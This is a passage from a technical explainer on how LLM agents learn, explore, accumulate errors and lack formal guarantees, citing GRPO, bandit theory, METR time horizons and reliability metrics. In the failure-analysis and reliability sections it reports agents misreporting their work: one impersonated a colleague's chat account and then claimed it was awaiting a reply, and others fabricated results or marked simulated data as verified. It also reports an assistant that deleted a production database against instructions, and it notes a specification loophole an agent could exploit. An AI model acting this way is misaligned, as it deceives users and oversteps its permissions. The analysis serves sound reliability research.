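Reinforcement learning can build experience into the weights. In a common method called GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and attempt i earns a total reward R_i. Every action in that attempt then gets the same score, called its advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

Training makes actions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If two attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0, the actions in the successful attempts each have an advantage of +1 and the rest have an advantage of −1. A useful step in a failed attempt therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure.

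Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, address this by adjusting the credit for each step according to the environment's response. In ALFWorld, the response "Nothing happens" lowers an action's credit, while a message that the agent has opened or picked up something raises it. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with some figures taken from earlier papers.

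| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompting | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Reflexion | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Huo and colleagues' method | 96.0% | 78.9% |

Training improved results far more than notes did, but the trained agents had practised in these same environments. Singh and colleagues found that gains from training on ordinary tasks may barely carry over when an assumption behind the usual strategy no longer holds.

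GRPO also learns nothing from the rewards when every attempt fails, because each reward R_i then equals the mean. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to turn on a red light bulb in a simulated science lab. The bulb was in another room, but the agent kept trying to focus on it without going there, and its score stagnated.

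One method combines notes with training. The agent writes tips after each attempt and uses them in some later attempts. Part of the training then makes the successful actions more likely even when the tips are not in the context. The relative improvement over GRPO was 128.6% in a science environment and 11.3% on WebShop.

### Exploration and regret

To find the bulb, the agent had to explore, that is, try actions that may not look best in order to learn more. The simplest mathematical setting for exploration is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success.

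Suppose an agent can deliver reports through server A, which works 60% of the time, or server B, which works 40% of the time. A greedy agent tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. There is a 0.4 · 0.4 = 16% chance that A fails on its first try and B succeeds. The agent then uses B forever, because B's success rate can never fall to A's rate of zero.

Regret measures the cost of such choices. It is the expected reward from always choosing the best option, minus the expected reward from the options the agent chose:

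regret after T choices = T · μ* − (μ_{a_1} + … + μ_{a_T})

Here μ_a is the true success rate of option a, and μ* is the highest of these rates. Each use of B results in 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 fewer deliveries on average than the best option. Over 100 choices, the unlucky greedy agent uses B 99 times, so its regret is 19.8 deliveries.

The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm avoids this trap by giving a bonus to options it has rarely tried. After t choices, of which n_a went to option a, it picks the option with the highest value of

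average for a + √(2 ln t / n_a)

Suppose that after ten choices, A has failed on its only try and B has succeeded on four of nine. A scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15 and B scores 0.44 + 0.72 = 1.16, so the algorithm tries A again.

A regret bound is a proof that regret cannot exceed a certain amount. For UCB with two options whose success rates differ by Δ, the standard bound on expected regret is

8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) · Δ

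In the server example, the bound is about 369 lost deliveries over 10,000 choices, whereas always choosing B would lose 2,000. Over 100 choices, the bound is 185, which is useless because the regret can't exceed 20. The bound guarantees that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero in the long run, but it doesn't rule out any individual mistake.

The proof assumes that the success rates stay fixed, that outcomes are independent, and that one choice does not affect what the agent can do later. An agent working with real files can easily break the last assumption, for instance by deleting the only copy of a report. The bound also applies only to the algorithm, and a language model choosing between the same servers has no such bound.

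Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested whether language models explore well. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeatedly chose between buttons. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never returned to it. A shorter test could have hidden this failure, because some runs happened to settle on the best button, which made GPT-4's median reward over 100 rounds higher than that of the UCB algorithm.

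Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when its prompt combined a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and running averages calculated by the harness. In 40 longer runs, GPT-4 went the whole second half without pressing the best button 3% of the time when given the averages and 12% of the time when given the raw history.

Those models are old, but newer ones still varied in how well they explored in 2026. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) tested 13 models on a search of a hidden grid for locations they had to visit in a certain order. When a model needed to explore, a move counted as an exploration error if it brought the agent no closer to an unvisited cell or extended a pointless loop. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal every time, while weaker models often went back over places they had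 already seen.

Across the 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success. This relationship is partly built into the task, since an agent can't finish without finding the locations. The experiments that changed the prompt or harness are more informative. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. In a separate comparison, giving it an organised record of the map and tasks raised the rate from 63.0% to 92.6%.

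Agents can also struggle with noisy results. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of simulated lab measurements, in which a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. Three models used most of their measurements to retest candidates. Another trusted single readings too much on one dataset, where all five models made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy.

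### Learning unfamiliar environments

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harder test of exploration built by the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but receives no instructions or description of the goal. It has to work out each game's rules by playing, then apply them over at least six levels. The score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored below 1%.

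Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on what the harness kept between actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. This harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that keeping this reasoning and summarising old context tripled the scores. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

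ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it represented the games' rules as short logical statements. Later models have scored higher with the standard harness.

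The best agents can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game without any change to their weights, about as efficiently as people do. These games are easier to learn from than a real computer because nothing changes between the agent's actions, and some have an undo button. The scoring also counts only actions in the game, so an agent can reason at any length without penalty.

### Safe policy improvement

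An agent may do worse after learning something new, as the competing memory methods in *DAEDALUS* sometimes did. Safe policy improvement methods are designed to rule this out. As Delgrange describes them, they keep every model of the environment that is consistent with the data so far, and accept a new policy only if it can be certified as an improvement under all of those models.

Let 𝓜 be this set of plausible models, and J_M(π) the average performance of policy π if model M is correct. The method replaces the old policy π with a new one π′ only if

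J_M(π′) ≥ J_M(π) for every M in 𝓜

If 𝓜 contains the true environment with probability 95%, an accepted policy has at least a 95% chance of being no worse than the old one. Some versions allow a small, stated drop in performance.

Suppose the data are consistent with a success rate of 70–80% for an agent's old way of delivering reports and 65–90% for a new way. The new way may well be better, but the method rejects it because it is worse under some plausible models. If further runs narrow the new way's range to 82–88%, the method accepts it.

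Narrowing the range takes a lot of data. A standard inequality gives a 95% range of about ±14 points after 100 independent attempts and ±1.4 points after 10,000. The classical methods need enough data about each relevant action in each state. Delgrange notes that they therefore work in small, table-like settings but do not scale to general ones. Newer theory extends the guarantee to deep reinforcement learning, but it does not yet provide practical algorithms in which the agent uses its model of the environment to choose actions.

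An agent that adapts through text does not meet these conditions. Its state would have to include the context, and long contexts are almost never identical, so it can't gather repeated data about each one. It has no explicit set of plausible environments, and the real environment may change while it is learning. It also has no acceptance test, so a note added by the harness can immediately change π(· | C, m) for every task that includes it, whether or not the change is an improvement. GRPO usually limits how far each update moves the policy, but a small update can still make the policy worse.

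Developers can approximate an acceptance test by running the agent on a fixed set of tasks with and without a new note. This can give good statistical evidence of the note's effect on similar tasks, if the tests measure everything that matters.

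## How errors accumulate in long runs and vary between runs

Tests on short tasks can overstate how well an agent will do on long ones, because each extra action is another chance to go wrong. In our report example, saving one file takes a few commands, but the agent may need several hundred if the report has to use figures from forty files.

### A constant chance of error

Yang's model of retries treated a task as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. If each step goes right with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate, which is its horizon:

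n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance that a step is right (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it gives the agent the same chance of finishing a task about ten times as long.

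Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can hide rapid progress. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented similar reasoning about compounding errors on a slide declaring that language models of this kind are doomed. Both arguments depend on the error rate staying constant and the model never correcting a mistake.

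### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong.

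All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most about 95.5% per turn. Its first-turn accuracy was higher than that, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

The fall had two likely causes, the growing length of the context and the build-up of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

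Self-conditioning resembles the copying of failed calls that Gumaan measured in small models. But copying was weaker in the larger models, whereas self-conditioning did not shrink with size. The two experiments measured different things, since a model that makes a new addition error is not copying an old answer.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. When they reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern of the text. Another possible reason they give is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers when they reasoned about a new one. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason,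 but prompting them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem.

Reasoning also let models do more work in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, an 80% success rate would mean about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

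These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in ALFWorld and WebShop, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic. A model that reasons well can still mislead itself in a long run, as the Claude models did in Anthropic's security exercises.

### What recovery changes

The formula p^n also assumes that mistakes cannot be corrected. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, shows how much the accumulation of errors depends on whether the program can correct them.

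In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a learner that has trained only on situations the expert encounters, and that makes a mistake in those situations with probability ε. A mistake may take it somewhere the expert never goes, where its training is no help. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first of T steps costs T steps, one at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most about

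ε · T + ε · (T − 1) + … + ε · 1 = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

which is within the bound of εT² that they proved. If ε is 0.001, the bound allows 10 wrong steps in a 100-step task. For a 1,000-step task it allows 1,000, so the learner could get everything wrong.

If the learner can always recover, so that each mistake accounts for at most u wrong steps, the bound becomes uεT, which grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. If u is 5, the 1,000-step task has at most five wrong steps on average. A learner can learn to recover by practising in the situations that its own mistakes create. This may be why Shen and colleagues got better results when the training data included errors and their corrections.

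Repairing mistakes has a similar effect on the horizon. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. The 50% horizon then rises from 69 steps to about 693, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. The agent's overall error rate matters less than its rate of unrepaired mistakes.

Another option is to catch mistakes before they take effect. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly.

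It treated each move as a separate small problem. The software sampled several answers from the model and accepted one only when it was ahead of the alternatives by a set number of votes, k. If there are two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability p, the chance of accepting the wrong one is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The system would then complete all the moves without an error about 99% of the time, using only about four samples per move. With k = 3, the chance of a perfect run would be about 34%, and with no voting it would be practically zero.

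This result shows that errors don't have to overwhelm a long run, but it depends on conditions that most agent tasks don't meet. The puzzle splits into tiny steps, each with one right answer, and the method for choosing the next move is known in advance. Each step also starts from a short description of the current position, so earlier conversations can't influence it. Voting helps only if mistakes are fairly independent. If a model is wrong more often than right about a certain kind of step, voting makes a wrong answer even more likely. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved results only slightly on their addition task.

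### Where failed runs went wrong

Studies of recorded failures can show whether agents recover from their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

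Wang and colleagues then analysed 95 failed runs, drawn from two public collections, in which several agents worked together on a task. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. They also recorded whether anything in the run contradicted the resulting error, and how the agents responded.

In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault occurred only 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Of all 95 faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a result for a search that the agent never performed.

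In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent, assigned to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

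Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or plan, though four removed part of it. Typically, the agents wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in a different form. Restoring the agents to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored run would probably have repeated it.

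The study sampled only failed runs, which helps explain why it found no response that worked. Runs in which the agents fully corrected their mistake would often have succeeded and so been left out. The study therefore can't show how often agents recover, or how often contradictory evidence appears in successful runs. It does show that many failures were avoidable with information the agents already had.

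The annotations are also uncertain because an AI system, Claude, made them, and no human repeated the work. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues compared the origin Claude identified with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier choice is to be expected when a wrong assumption enters the plan before an agent acts on it.

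All of the runs came from multi-agent systems, where one agent can pass a false belief to another. In ten runs, the fault began with coordination at the start of the task, usually because a managing agent garbled the assignment or gave its team a different one. A single agent can't fail in quite this way, but early errors don't seem to be limited to teams. Wang and colleagues cite *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

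Some failures had little to do with any agent's judgement. A text search of the larger collection found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's original labels attributed 21 of those failures to a different agent.

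### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Step counts are a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may use a single script where another uses fifty commands. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, then had models attempt the same ones. They defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

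METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the model's 50% horizon, its estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that an agent works for ten hours. It may finish in minutes, or fail in minutes.

The longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and was about an hour in March 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

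A user who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will need more than a 50% chance of success. If failures struck at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The measured gap is much wider. METR's estimates for GPT-4 were 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, or about 14 to 1.

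Data from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents succeeded on 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate per hour were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so agents would have succeeded on only about 21% of the longer tasks.

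Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the constant-rate model predicts. Recovery is one possible reason, but differences between tasks could produce the same pattern without it. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1 per hour of human time on half of all tasks, and 0.01 per hour on the other half. Its average success rate on tasks of length t hours is

½ · e^(−t) + ½ · e^(−0.01t)

Here the success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about half an hour and to 50% for tasks of about 3.4 hours, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1, even though each task's failure rate is constant. The agent fails many short tasks because they are the kind it is bad at. For a user, the kind of task may matter more than its length.

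The horizons are also rough estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the benchmark had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of these were guesses, and that the best models were close to solving every task in it. METR's November update added longer tasks.

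In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could affect the trend, but the analysis couldn't test for this bias.

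Equal steps on METR's scale may not represent equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a modest improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one.

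### Do the horizons predict real work?

METR's tasks lack some of the complications of most jobs. Software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, and few require the careful use of a limited resource. METR acknowledged these differences in 2025, and Witkin lists them in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers, and criticises METR for relying on a small, unrepresentative group of people to measure how long the tasks take humans.

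Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, either. An agent that makes many reversible mistakes and few irreversible ones could therefore have a long horizon on these tasks, but a much shorter one in a company where some mistakes delete data or send money.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's results with figures that AI companies have published about their own work. Naam puts the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with 80% success, at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks and broken tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, was 4 hours. Estimates that extend METR's scale to later models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

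Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. This could account for most of the gap at 50% success, because OpenAI's agents succeeded on nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

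That explanation alone doesn't account for the whole gap at 80%. The rest may come from short tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If an agent fails most tasks of a certain kind, making those tasks shorter will not raise its success rate on them to 80%.

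Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Without that help, some of those runs would presumably have failed.

The claim that agents are improving at real work is less disputed. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam accepts that capabilities are growing but argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend.

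Progress also depends on whether a task has a checkable answer. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

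METR's horizons are therefore good evidence that agents can complete increasingly long tasks, but they aren't enough for a user to decide how long a task to give an agent without checking its work. The user would need results from similar tasks, at a success rate high enough for the job.

### The same task, run again

An average success rate can also obscure how an agent's results vary. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts might solve each task four times out of five, or it might solve 80% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest.

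Two measures distinguish these agents. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose both agents write a report every weekday. Averaged over many kinds of report, their results for a week of five attempts at the same one are:

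| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every report | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of reports, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent can do any of the reports, but in two out of every three weeks it will fail at least once. The second agent is much easier to work with, because after one trial the user knows which reports it can handle. An agent would need to succeed on 99.5% of its attempts to have a 90% chance of getting through 20 working days without a failure.

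The right measure depends on how people use the agent. pass@k suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that passes the tests. When an agent acts without supervision, pass^k is more useful, because a customer who receives the wrong refund isn't helped if another attempt would have been right.

Researchers can run an agent repeatedly on the same task to estimate pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, and pass@3, the chance that at least one of three succeeds. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to choose three of the five. Four of these contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%.

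The most obvious source of variation is the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which ought to make every run the same.

Two runs of an agent on the same task often differ even when the model always picks the most probable token, partly because of how computers round numbers. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds huge quantities of numbers to calculate its probabilities, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. That token may lead to a different command and a different observation, and the two runs can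 then diverge completely.

Runs also vary because the environment changes, for instance when a website is updated or a request times out, and because users phrase the same request differently.

### Measuring reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of these differences, based on how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

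| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use each kind of action about equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of time, money and computing |
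| Robustness | Faults | How much of its normal success the agent keeps when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much it keeps when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
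| Predictability | Brier score | How close its confidence is to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break rules |

For outcome consistency, the researchers calculate the share p̂ of successful runs for each task and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three score 0.04. With only five runs per task, the score is slightly too high, because an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still score 0.2 on average.

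The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Temperature was zero except for reasoning models, which don't let users change it.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They chose similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

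Most models coped well with the tool faults the researchers introduced at random. Singh and colleagues found large adaptation gaps, but they made permanent changes that targeted an assumption behind the agent's usual strategy. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble than tool faults did. A model could handle a failed database request yet do worse because the user wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

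Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning they estimate more accurately how often they succeed. But on GAIA they are no better than earlier models at identifying which of their answers are wrong, and some of the newest are worse. If 80% of an agent's reports are correct and it gives each one a confidence of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which reports to check.

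The results depend on the quality of the benchmarks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Almost every model's predictability improved on this smaller set, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and the results might differ with another.

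An agent that always succeeds has perfect outcome consistency, but until agents reach that point, their accuracy can rise without their consistency improving. If an agent goes from failing a task every time to solving it in three runs out of five, its accuracy on that task rises from zero to 60%, but its consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the weak progress on consistency may therefore come from agents starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time, which leaves users better off if someone checks the results.

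Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were mild or moderate. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, but a single one can cause serious harm. Outside the benchmarks, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

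## What a formal guarantee requires and what agents lack

An instruction like the one Replit's assistant violated can make an action less likely but can't rule it out. A formal guarantee would be a proof, covering every trajectory the agent could produce, that the action never happens or that its probability stays below some limit.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has four parts:

- a policy π, which selects the actions
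- a model M of the environment, which lists the observations that can follow each action, with their probabilities where somebody knows them
- a specification φ, a precise statement that each trajectory either satisfies or violates
- a proof that connects the other three

In the strongest form, the proof establishes that every trajectory of π in M satisfies φ. A weaker form allows a small probability of failure δ:

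P(trajectory satisfies φ | π, M) ≥ 1 − δ

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the same structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call M the world model and φ the safety specification, and add a verifier, a program that produces a proof others can check. They accept the weaker form as well as the strong one.

Both forms depend on M, so even a correct proof won't protect the user if the real computer does something M leaves out. The same is true of regret bounds and safe policy improvement, which are guarantees about average performance rather than single trajectories.

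### The report example in temporal logic

In 1977 Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for describing how programs behave over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", a specification for our report example could be

φ = F saved ∧ G ¬outside

Here "saved" means the report is in /workspace, and "outside" means the agent has changed something outside /workspace. In words, the agent eventually writes the report and never changes anything outside the directory.

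| What the agent does | F saved | G ¬outside | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the report in /workspace | True | True | True |
| Finds the directory read-only and tells the user | False | True | False |
| Saves the report in /tmp instead | False | False | False |
| Saves the report, then deletes a file elsewhere | True | False | False |

A single change outside /workspace permanently violates G ¬outside, one half of φ. The other half, F saved, is harder to refute because an agent that has not saved the report after 1,000 actions might still save it later. With a deadline of, say, 50 actions, a program could check at the end of each run whether the agent saved the report in time.

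The formula is precise but a poor match for what the user wants. An empty file called report.md may count as "saved". φ also doesn't rule out the agent announcing a report that doesn't exist. Ruling that out would require a further condition, G (announced → saved). And the honest agent in the second row fails under φ, even though it may have had no permitted way to succeed.

One repair is to require the report only if the directory stays writable:

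(G writable → F saved) ∧ G ¬outside

The formula has a loophole, because an agent could satisfy it without writing anything by making /workspace read-only, which makes "G writable" false.

### Building a controller that is correct by construction

Reactive synthesis starts from M and φ and computes a policy that satisfies φ, if one exists. A small model of the report example illustrates this. In the model, /workspace can become read-only at any moment, but if the agent asks for access, the user always grants it and then leaves the setting alone until the report is saved.

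| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| W: writable, no report | Write | S or R |
| R: read-only, no report | Wait | R or W |
| R: read-only, no report | Save in /tmp | X |
| R: read-only, no report | Ask for access | U |
| U: access granted, no report | Write | S |
| S: report saved | None | – |
| X: something outside changed | None | – |

The algorithm works backwards from success. It starts with Z₀ = {S} and repeats one rule:

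Z_{k+1} = Z_k plus every state that has an action whose possible results all lie in Z_k

The first round adds U, because writing there can only lead to S. The second adds R, because asking for access can only lead to U. The third adds W, because writing there leads to S or R, which are both already in the set, and no round adds X.

In each state, the controller takes the action that put that state in the set. It writes in W and U, and asks in R. It saves the report within three actions whatever the directory does, and it never changes anything outside. The calculation that found the controller also proves this, so nobody has to verify it afterwards.

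If the controller cannot ask for access, the first round adds nothing, since a write in W might lead to R. The algorithm then stops, having proved that no controller can guarantee success, because the directory could become read-only before every write and writable again during every wait. A language-model agent offers no such proof that a task is impossible.

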